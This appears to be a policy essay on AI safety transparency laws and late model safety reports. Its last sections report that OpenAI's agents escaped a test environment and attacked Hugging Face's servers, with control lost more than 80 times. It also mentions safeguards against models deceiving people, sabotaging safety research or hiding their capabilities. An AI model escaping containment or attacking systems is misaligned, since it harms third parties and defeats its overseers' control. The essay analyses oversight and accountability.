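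The remaining costs for start-ups are indirect. According to Brookings, some venture capital investors fear that customers and funders will expect start-ups to produce similar documents even though the law doesn't require start-ups to do so. Those investors would share the cost through the companies they own, but other investors now treat good governance as a sign that a company is ready to grow. The legal duties also begin all at once at the threshold, and some observers have argued, to Brookings or elsewhere, that a company might limit its training runs or arrange its business to stay just below it.

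The trade groups also made the opposite complaint in their joint letter, objecting that SB 53 focuses on a developer's size instead of a model's risk. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model. That is a fair criticism, but it conflicts with Lehane's request to exempt small companies, because a law that exempts every start-up would miss any dangerous model a start-up builds.

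The groups called a $1 million fine for a "paperwork error" excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. But $1 million is the maximum, and a court could fine a company far less for a trivial mistake. A 60-day correction period would defeat a release-day deadline, because a company could publish nothing at launch, add the report two months later and pay no fine. By then, the median leading model would already have lost its lead.

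### Rules for an unfinished science

Researchers are still working out how to test AI models. If a law had named the DNA-synthesis test that Anthropic now plans to retire, the company might have had to keep running it. Companies might also aim only to meet the legal requirements and stop looking for dangers the law doesn't cover.

The Business Software Alliance argued that the bill's central terms were too vague to measure. It asked how a developer could determine whether a model would "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths. It also considered independent audits premature, because AI auditors had no common professional standards like those in accounting. It instead recommended internal assessments, which the public would not normally see, and the voluntary risk-management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

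Much of this criticism concerned an earlier version of the bill. Legislators removed the audits, and the final Act lets each company choose its tests and danger thresholds. From 2027 the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the Act's definitions each year, which should help if computing power becomes a poor guide to danger. But only the legislature can adopt those recommendations, and it may be slow.

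Some scholars who are generally wary of regulation accept mandatory transparency. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls it "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* considers SB 53 a better first step than SB 1047, but adds that SB 53's value will depend on how the state carries it out.

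Compulsory reports can become a box-ticking exercise even when developers choose their own tests. A company's lawyers may cut a candid passage because the state could use it against the company. Brookings asks whether the reports will drift toward boilerplate, and this risk is one of the better reasons to prefer voluntary reports. SB 53 reduces it somewhat by protecting reasonable statements made in good faith, but a cautious lawyer may still prefer a short, vague summary.

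Another objection is that regulating large models may reassure people too much. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned of a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He signed SB 53 a year later, so he evidently did not think this objection ruled out all requirements.

### Several states, several rules

In a statement accompanying Lehane's letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules" that could slow innovation without improving safety. It counted about 1,000 bills moving through state legislatures that year. A company that had to write a different report for each state would spend time on formatting and legal review that it could spend on testing.

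The objection was more convincing in mid-2025, when the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found significant differences between bills in California, New York and Michigan. New York's bill would have prohibited some releases, while California's focused on transparency. The release-report rules that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted are nearly identical, so one document can satisfy all three. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, including in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts. States could still diverge, especially in how they interpret "substantially modified".

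Lehane proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued, with some justification, that federal agencies can run tests that need classified information and expertise that a state lacks. But the proposal would have removed the publication deadline for these developers, because the EU Code sets no date for its public summary and an agreement to let a federal agency test a model need not involve publishing anything.

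### Whether the state can compel the words

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to force people and companies to speak, as well as its power to silence them. Unlike the other objections, this one could lead a court to strike down a disclosure law even if the judges thought it was good policy.

The outcome depends heavily on which of three standards a court applies:

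| Standard | What the state has to show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it | The law usually fails |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going much further than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertising | A reasonable link to a legitimate interest, for factual and uncontroversial information about a product or service, without an undue burden | The law usually survives |

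A transparency law can fail in court, as one did in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report their content rules to the state, including whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X sued. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied strict scrutiny to the provisions on those categories and found them probably unconstitutional. The judges thought the provisions made companies reveal opinions on contested political subjects rather than facts about a product. California later settled and agreed not to enforce them.

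Under that reasoning, much of an SB 53 report looks safe from legal challenge because it states facts, such as a model's release date or its score on a virology test. A statement that the model poses a low risk of catastrophe is closer to an opinion, and experts disagree about such risks. California could reply that a developer only has to summarise an assessment it has already made, using thresholds it chose itself. The developer could answer that the state defined "catastrophic risk" and required developers to address it.

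Legislators could lower the legal risk by requiring only facts: the tests the company ran, the results, the thresholds and the safeguards. The company could then decide whether to add its overall judgement. This would make the law easier to defend, but readers would lose the explanation of why the company thought the model safe enough to release.

xAI's challenge to AB 2013 may soon clarify the question. The district judge who refused to block the law applied intermediate scrutiny, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The judge also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free-speech claim, as Lawfare noted. xAI has appealed and wants strict scrutiny. Transformer reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws too. Even a ruling for intermediate scrutiny would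 give companies a better basis for suing and might delay enforcement.

At a hearing on 18 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit judges seemed to doubt xAI's case. They cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). Judges' questions don't reliably predict their decision, and a win for California on training data would not settle whether the state can require developers to give an opinion about catastrophic risk.

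### OpenAI's change of position

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. The public record of that opposition is less clear. Lehane's letter did not mention SB 53, and OpenAI is not on the Assembly's list of opponents, although the Business Software Alliance, which counts OpenAI as a member, opposed the bill outright. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* (2026) therefore describes a change of emphasis, from asking California to defer to other rules to treating state laws as the foundation for a national one.

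OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Both requests concern the period before release. OpenAI made them a month after disclosing that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI said it aimed to raise "the safety and security bar across the industry". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI-control company AI Squared, suspects that the proposal could also create a "moat", because established companies can afford new safeguards more easily than newcomers. OpenAI said that its stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which gives it an interest in making its rivals face the same burdens.

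Kimura also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards may be both necessary and a moat against competitors. For now, the $500 million threshold limits the effect on competition. The suspicion would become more serious if legislators extended OpenAI's proposals to start-ups.

### One federal rule in place of state laws

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the White House on AI, drafted a compromise in 2025. Under it, large developers would accept a national transparency law, and in return the states would lose much of their power to regulate them for three years.

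The draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous 36 months to publish a safety framework. An advantage of this threshold over California's is that a start-up with $2 billion in research spending and no revenue would have to publish a full framework, whereas California would require it to publish only the basic facts.

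Companies with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States would also have to publish a "model specification" if minors might foreseeably use their products. This document explains how the company wants its AI to behave and which instructions take priority when they conflict. Developers of language models made mainly for children would have to publish one however many users they have.

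Ball's draft answers several objections above. It would not require companies to disclose trade secrets, and they could put sensitive details in a confidential annex. A company acting in good faith would have 30 days to correct minor technical defects, a much narrower concession than the 60 days the trade groups wanted. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the law nationwide.

But the draft does not require a safety report for each new model. A company would have to explain in its framework when it will repeat its tests and update its transparency documents "before or concurrently with deployment", but it would decide which changes are big enough to require this, unless the Commission made a rule. For three years, states could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose new disclosure duties on developers when they release a model. This would probably suspend SB 53's release-day deadline,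 although companies and states could argue about whether an existing duty is "new".

The public would therefore gain model specifications and a single national standard, but lose the guarantee of a report on each new frontier model. Congress could keep that guarantee by adding a short report for each model, due at release, to Ball's framework requirement. Companies would still have only one set of rules.

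## Whether voluntary promises got reports out on time

Seven leading AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would publish safety reports. The promises included no deadline, and no American law set one until California's took effect in January 2026. Before then, some reports came out within a day of the model, some took three to six weeks, and OpenAI said it would publish none for GPT-4.1.

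### How late the reports were

Developers publish most of their test results when they release the model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) collected developers' own results on social impacts such as fairness, and found that 1,302 of them (87%) came out at release and 191 (13%) later. For example, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 to software developers without a report, and its fairness results came out a year and a half later. The later results tended to be more comprehensive, which fits Greenblatt's view that writers need time, but the paper still describes them as less useful in practice. It calls these findings preliminary because it covers so few late results.

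The 87% figure probably overstates how punctual the industry was. It covers only results that companies eventually published, so models with no report do not lower it. The results also concern social impacts, and companies may publish a fairness score sooner than a finding about biological weapons.

The releases in the next table have the opposite bias, because most of them drew complaints at the time.

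| Release | Public access | Safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | Early 2025 | System card, before 9 April 2025 | "Weeks" |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Model card, 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Longer technical report, late June 2025 | About three months |
| Meta's Llama 4 | April 2025 | Model card, by 9 April 2025 | A few days at most |
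| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None; OpenAI declined to publish one | No report |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | Safety report, by 17 April 2025 | One day at most |
| xAI's Grok models before Grok 4 | Before July 2025 | None by 17 July 2025 | No report by then |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card dated 20 August 2025 | 42 days at most |
| Update to ChatGPT's default model | 3 October 2025 | Addendum dated 27 October 2025 | 24 days |

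A rule allowing 30 days after release would have permitted two of the delays, the 22 days for Gemini's first card and the 24 days for the ChatGPT update. It would therefore have given people who were angry about Gemini in 2025 little beyond a guarantee that the wait would end. The median leading model stays ahead for 49 days. The delay for Gemini's first card was 45% of that time, and the delay for Grok 4's was as much as 86%.

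### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025. It claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published nothing about safety tests. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* describes what happened next.

Google gave two explanations for the missing report within two days. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). On 3 April the head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because Google considered the release "experimental". The first explanation suggests that Google was late with a report it owed, while the second suggests that it did not owe one yet.

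Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after it released the model to the public. By then it was calling the model a "preview". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the six-page card "meager". He said Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or might have adopted a policy of holding back results until every Google user had the model. A Google spokesperson said any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

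Google's public statements did not settle whether Bankston's first suspicion was right. The spokesperson had said that Google ran development evaluations and assurance evaluations before release. In its card, Google treated its dangerous-capability evaluations as a separate exercise under its safety framework and did not date them. It added that tests on the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google may have finished all its tests on the new model by 25 March, or it may have relied partly on the old results when it released the model.

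Google released the information gradually, so the delay was longer than 22 days for readers who needed the later documents. It revised the card on 28 April, 34 days after release, and again on 9 May, after 45 days. The May edition is well over six pages long and includes results for each dangerous capability, including the alert for help with cyberattacks. A longer report followed in late June.

#### The dispute over outside testing

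In the Seoul commitments of 2024, Google promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models. Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 9 April Google had not answered. PauseAI notes that the first card did not mention outside testing. The revision of 28 April referred to "third party external testers" without naming them. The May edition shows that these testers covered chemistry, for which Google ran no open-ended expert assessments of its own, but Google reported only its internal results in that section.

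On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in the open letter that PauseAI published. They wanted a timetable, a clear definition of deployment, and a statement of which agencies and other outsiders tested each model and when. Google DeepMind told Nolan the same day that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute was among the testers of its models, including Gemini 2.5. It had left that question open for more than four months. It did not say when the testing took place, but Google told *Time* magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it on 25 March.

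PauseAI also accuses Google of explicitly violating the Seoul commitment to explain the role of outsiders. This charge is stronger than its complaint about assessing risks before deployment, because Google received a direct question about governments in April and could have answered it in one sentence without revealing anything dangerous. The other complaint is harder to prove because Google says it tested the model before release, and under the commitment companies need to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The White House commitments covered a model this strong but set no deadline, so the delay itself probably broke no promise.

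### Deep research and GPT-4.1

OpenAI had also published late earlier that year. According to Nolan and Kahn, it released the system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, weeks after launching the tool. Like Google, OpenAI had signed the White House commitments.

In April, OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reason was that the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. That same week, it published a report on o3 and o4-mini within a day of releasing them, so it could report quickly when it thought a report was due.

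OpenAI had a reasonable argument, because if a stronger model has passed its safety tests, a weaker one from the same company is probably not more dangerous. But "many benchmarks" does not mean all benchmarks, and a model that is weaker overall may still be better at one dangerous task or have different safeguards. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose tests had found some risk below the company's limits. Without new results, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed those limits.

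### Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report. At the launch event, Musk called the model "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything" (*xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, Axios, 2025). A week later xAI had still not published a report, and it did not reply when Nolan, reporting for *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025), asked whether one existed. Earlier Grok models had no reports either. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but he did not give the results.

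xAI had never signed the White House commitments. It had signed the Seoul ones, which do not require a report on each model. The missing card was therefore a clearer break with what other companies did than with anything xAI had promised.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "last updated" on 20 August, 42 days after the launch. An earlier edition may have appeared after mid-July, so 42 days is the longest the gap could have been. The card's most worrying results concern biology. On a test of spotting errors in laboratory protocols, the two versions of Grok 4 scored 47% and 44%, compared with 38.4% for human experts. On a test of practical virology they scored 60% and 71%, compared with 22.1% for the experts. In response, xAI had put filters for biological weapons on all its products, and it rated the overall risk of malicious use as low.

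The card does not give the date when xAI switched on those filters. It covers the versions "now available to our customers" and the safeguards in place "as of this writing". Between the launch and the card's publication, xAI changed Grok 4's standing instructions to stop it from searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own. According to the card, xAI relies on such instructions as its main remedy for deception and political bias. The card's scores may therefore describe a safer product than the one people used at launch on 9 July.

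After that, xAI kept publishing. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November and refers to another card for Grok 4 Fast.

### What two scorecards measured

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked beyond the disputed releases to measure how well companies kept their promises in general. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they scored all 16 companies that had signed the commitments by 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and searched each company's public documents up to 31 December 2024 for answers. For questions about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, so a zero could mean that it had done nothing or that it had disclosed nothing.

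Two researchers scored every question independently and agreed on 363 of 480 judgements, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments, which also makes it harder to prove that a company broke one.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Public reporting was one of the better areas, with an average of 64%. But the average hides a large difference between the things companies report:

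| Question | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Does the company report what its model can do? | 16 |
| Does it report which uses are inappropriate? | 15 |
| Does it report its safety evaluations? | 5 |

Every company described its model's capabilities, which also helps to sell the model. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got credit for reporting safety evaluations. IBM missed that point but still scored higher on reporting than OpenAI, with six of the seven points to OpenAI's five. OpenAI lost the points for describing limitations and appropriate uses.

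The study did not score punctuality, so a company that published its report six months after release got the same point as one that published on release day. Google had six of the seven reporting points at the end of 2024, but less than three months later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. The scores were a poor guide to when companies would publish their next reports.

The scores also cannot show that the promises made companies publish. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to comply. The researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices matched the commitments better. They recommend that, six months after making a promise, companies publish an account of what they have done, so that outsiders can see what changed.

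The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a later period and more than one set of promises. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models came close to a danger threshold. The reviewers' complaints included a "moving goalpost".

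Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding. That is fair for pledges to pause, but it does not show that companies published less, because the three leading companies got their highest grades for information sharing (a B+ for Anthropic and a B- for each of the other two). Reporting disrupts a company's work much less than pausing its best model does, so companies may well keep a promise to publish after abandoning a promise to pause. The grades also depend on the judgement of the reviewers, who chose their own weights. Axios notes that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

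### Ways around a promise

Companies rarely said they would ignore a commitment. It was easier to call the release something else, decide that the promise didn't cover the model, or change the promise.

Google's use of "experimental" is the clearest example of relabelling. The April card called the model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". In a footnote to the May edition, Google explained that it now called the same model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" to distinguish it from a newer preview. The April card was 22 days late if the deadline was the day the public could first use the model, but at most 13 days late if it was the day Google began calling the model a preview, since Google still called it experimental on 3 April.

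OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 depends on what "frontier" means. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If that frontier is fixed at mid-2023, any model stronger than those available then needs a report. GPT-4.1 would probably need one, since OpenAI considered it better than GPT-4o, itself a successor to GPT-4. If the frontier instead rises with each new record, only a model stronger than every rival needs a report, so GPT-4.1 would be exempt, as would any strong model that came second.

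When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. That brought in companies behind the industry leaders, but a company could still release its second-best model without a report. That model may be the one most people use if it is cheaper or faster. A fixed threshold of computing power, like California's, at least does not rise whenever a rival releases a better model.

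Rewriting a promise is the most open of the three options, because readers can compare the old text with the new. In the same week that it declined to report on GPT-4.1, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework and removed persuasion, meaning a model's ability to manipulate people, from the risks it would assess before release. The framework promises to publish results only for the risks OpenAI tracks, so removing a risk also shortens the report. Kahn and Nolan found that some experts praised OpenAI for explaining its release policy more clearly, while others were alarmed by the update.

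Google's plan to publish a detailed technical report only once per model family also narrows what readers can expect. Bankston worried that Google would stop publishing separate results for versions it had trained further for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity. Such versions can behave very differently from the original model. A company may have good reasons for any of these changes, but under a voluntary system it can make them without anyone's agreement.

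### Pressure in place of penalties

The Biden administration collected the companies' promises in 2023 but set up no way to check them, and it left office in January 2025. The Trump administration cancelled Biden's executive order on AI but not the companies' commitments. It favoured lighter regulation and had little reason to chase late reports, so others had to do it.

Google published its card two weeks after Fortune received its first statement and one week after Fortune reported that the card was missing, which suggests that press attention helped. But Google had already called the report "forthcoming" before either article appeared, so it may have published on 16 April anyway. Reporters' questions clearly did get Google to explain itself, since it made the "experimental" argument in answer to a reporter. When the press asked about GPT-4.1, OpenAI gave an explanation but did not publish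 a report. OpenAI had published the deep research card before Nolan and Kahn wrote about the delay, so their article cannot have prompted its release.

Grok 4's card also came out about five weeks after bad publicity, but the publicity was not the only possible cause. The card is dated August 2025, the same month that xAI issued its Risk Management Framework and that the EU expected signatories of its Code of Practice to start following the code. The card mentions customers in the EU. xAI may have been responding to critics, to European officials or to both, and it has not publicly said which.

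Open letters had limited effect on publication. When the 60 lawmakers wrote to Google DeepMind, the card and the longer report were already public, so the letter could not have prompted either. It fairly clearly led Google to confirm that the UK institute had tested its models, since Google did so in its response to the accusations. But the response did not include the timetable the lawmakers wanted. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's office in June, the same month the longer report came out, but Google had already said in April that it would publish the report when the model was finished.

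Scorecards work more slowly. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey it sends to companies for the Index was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He said more than half of the companies had answered the latest survey, after almost no interest at first. Tegmark has an obvious interest in believing this, and answering a survey doesn't show that a company publishes its reports sooner. Nobody has linked the publication of a particular safety report to a bad grade. Low grades also do little to a company that ignores them. xAI, for example, did not answer the survey, and its grade fell from a D to an F.

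Some evidence from outside AI suggests that scorecards can help indirectly. Wang and colleagues cite research on an index that has ranked telecommunications and technology companies on users' rights since 2015. Interviews with companies and civil-society groups indicated that the rankings gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information. On that account, a scorecard mainly helps people who campaign through letters and the press.

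Pressure from staff is the hardest kind to observe, because employees usually complain in private. The public criticism of Grok 4 came from Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, who called the missing report "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers. xAI's card appeared about a month later, but there is no evidence that his comments contributed to it. Researchers at rival companies understand what is missing better than most journalists do, but their criticism is easier to dismiss because their employers gain when a competitor looks careless.

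#### Could a broken promise be deceptive?

In theory, a court could enforce voluntary promises that public criticism could not. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and state attorneys general have similar powers under state law. If a company advertised that it publishes a safety report with every major model, and customers chose its products partly for that reason, a missing report could make the advertisement deceptive.

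The promises of 2023 and 2024 would be a weak basis for a deception case. An official would have to show that the company misled consumers about something that mattered to them, and few customers have read the White House commitments. A company that published three weeks after release could reply that it had never given a date, and one that published nothing could reply, as OpenAI did, that the model was not covered. A company that meant to publish and later changed its mind is also harder to accuse of deception than one that never intended to. A promise on a product page to publish by a specific date would be much easier to enforce, which gives cautious lawyers another reason to keep such promises vague.

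Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, claiming that the company knowingly released unsafe products. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026), he later sought an injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. The reported claim is about the products, not a promise to publish reports about them, so a win for Florida would not establish that a late report is deceptive.

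In 2025, critics who wanted a company to publish a report on time had to argue about what it had meant by "release" or "frontier", and they could not take the argument further if the company disagreed. By September 2026, they could cite a statute. That month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have broken California's law by failing to publish risk assessments, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

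## Whether legal deadlines are obeyed and enforced

California's release-day deadline, set by SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had published reports on several of their main models on or near release day, and no company was publicly known to have paid a fine under the law. During the law's first year, OpenAI faced a detailed accusation that it had broken SB 53, and California relied on older laws in a lawsuit.

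### Release and report dates in 2026

| Release | First outside access | Safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | Safety report, with the model | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | System card, by 6 February | One day at most |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | Separate report on sabotage risk, 10 February | Five days |
| Claude Mythos Preview (vetted users only) | April | System card, April | Less than a month |
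| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | System card, 9 June | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | System card, 1 September | None |
| GPT-6.2 | Autumn | System card, by the end of launch day | None |

These gaps are much shorter than the worst in 2025, when the public waited 22 days for a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 42 days for one on Grok 4. But the table covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether Google and xAI have also become faster. Google's Gemini 3.5 models, Meta's Muse Spark and the newer versions of Grok would be a better test of the law, because Anthropic was already publishing on release day without the law.

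OpenAI's improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because in 2025 it was already prompt with reports for its leading reasoning models and late only with those for less prominent releases. The OpenAI models in the table are major releases, so they show only that OpenAI is still prompt with the models that get the most attention. Smaller releases and updates would be a better test, but for those a company can argue that the Act requires no new report.

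Even a clear improvement would not prove that the law caused it, because the EU's Code of Practice and bad publicity were already pushing companies to publish. xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025 with a model card of the same date, six weeks before California's deadline applied. Governor Newsom had already signed the Act, so xAI may have been preparing for it, or may have been responding to criticism of Grok 4.

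A better method would be to compare developers that the law covers with developers that it does not, before and after it took effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average wait fell from 20 days to 2 for covered developers and from 20 days to 12 for the others. Since the others improved by 8 days without the law, we could reasonably credit the law with about 10 of the 18 days. This comparison is difficult in practice because nearly all the leading American developers are covered, many companies do not disclose how much computing power they used, and developers that are not covered may copy those that are.

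### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within days of a release and concerned missing safeguards, not a late report. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required for that category.

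Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. A company that left out a required safeguard would violate SB 53 even if it had published every document on time.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. According to OpenAI, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had included a clarification in the model's safety report.

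One of the two remaining disputes was about whether the text was clear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI ought to have fixed any unclear wording before the launch.

The two sides also disagreed about the evidence on whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI has no definitive test of this ability. It relied on proxy tests, which measure something related, and on the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule the ability out, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The model's autonomy matters only under OpenAI's reading of the text, not the Midas Project's. If OpenAI's reading is right, the case depends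 on this evidence, and a court would have to decide how much proof a company needs before it can leave out a safeguard.

SB 53 makes the dispute over wording more important than it would have been a year earlier. If a company can use a new model's report to reinterpret an inconvenient sentence in its framework, it can avoid having to publish and justify a change to the framework. But every long policy contains some unclear sentences, and a company that explains its interpretation in public at least lets critics dispute it.

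The Midas Project could make its case quickly because the report came out with the model. Supporters of a release-day deadline had hoped for this kind of check. The report gave OpenAI's interpretation of the framework and its finding on autonomy. Without those, outsiders would still have known about the "High" rating, which Altman had announced, but they could only have asked whether the safeguards were in place. If OpenAI had taken as long as xAI may have taken with Grok 4, the argument would not have started until mid-March.

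The check went no further because the Act gives private parties no right to sue a developer for noncompliance (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Bonta has apparently announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then. He may have examined the complaint and rejected it, may still be working on it, or may never have taken it up.

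The Midas Project's September complaint concerned deadlines more directly, because it accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments for newer models. If a report is published on time but lacks a required summary, that summary is late, and the dates in the table above would not show it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. On September 30, he said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta*. Around the start of October, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026), he described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's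 cybersecurity incidents and said his department was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models in an environment they could escape from, despite knowing the models were dangerous, and of misleading the public about its safeguards. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the suit's two claims, neither of which is for the penalty in SB 53. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

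Part of Bonta's argument still resembles the Midas Project's. He alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring customers that it monitored its models closely. If he wins on that point, a company's safety promises, including those about models it never releases, could be enforceable in California even where SB 53 does not apply. But the promises in the suit concern safeguards and monitoring, not publication dates.

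OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

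The older laws give Bonta remedies that SB 53 lacks. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. The fines could be small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of misleading statements.

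### Why SB 53 did not catch the attack

About 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, but California's main AI safety law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

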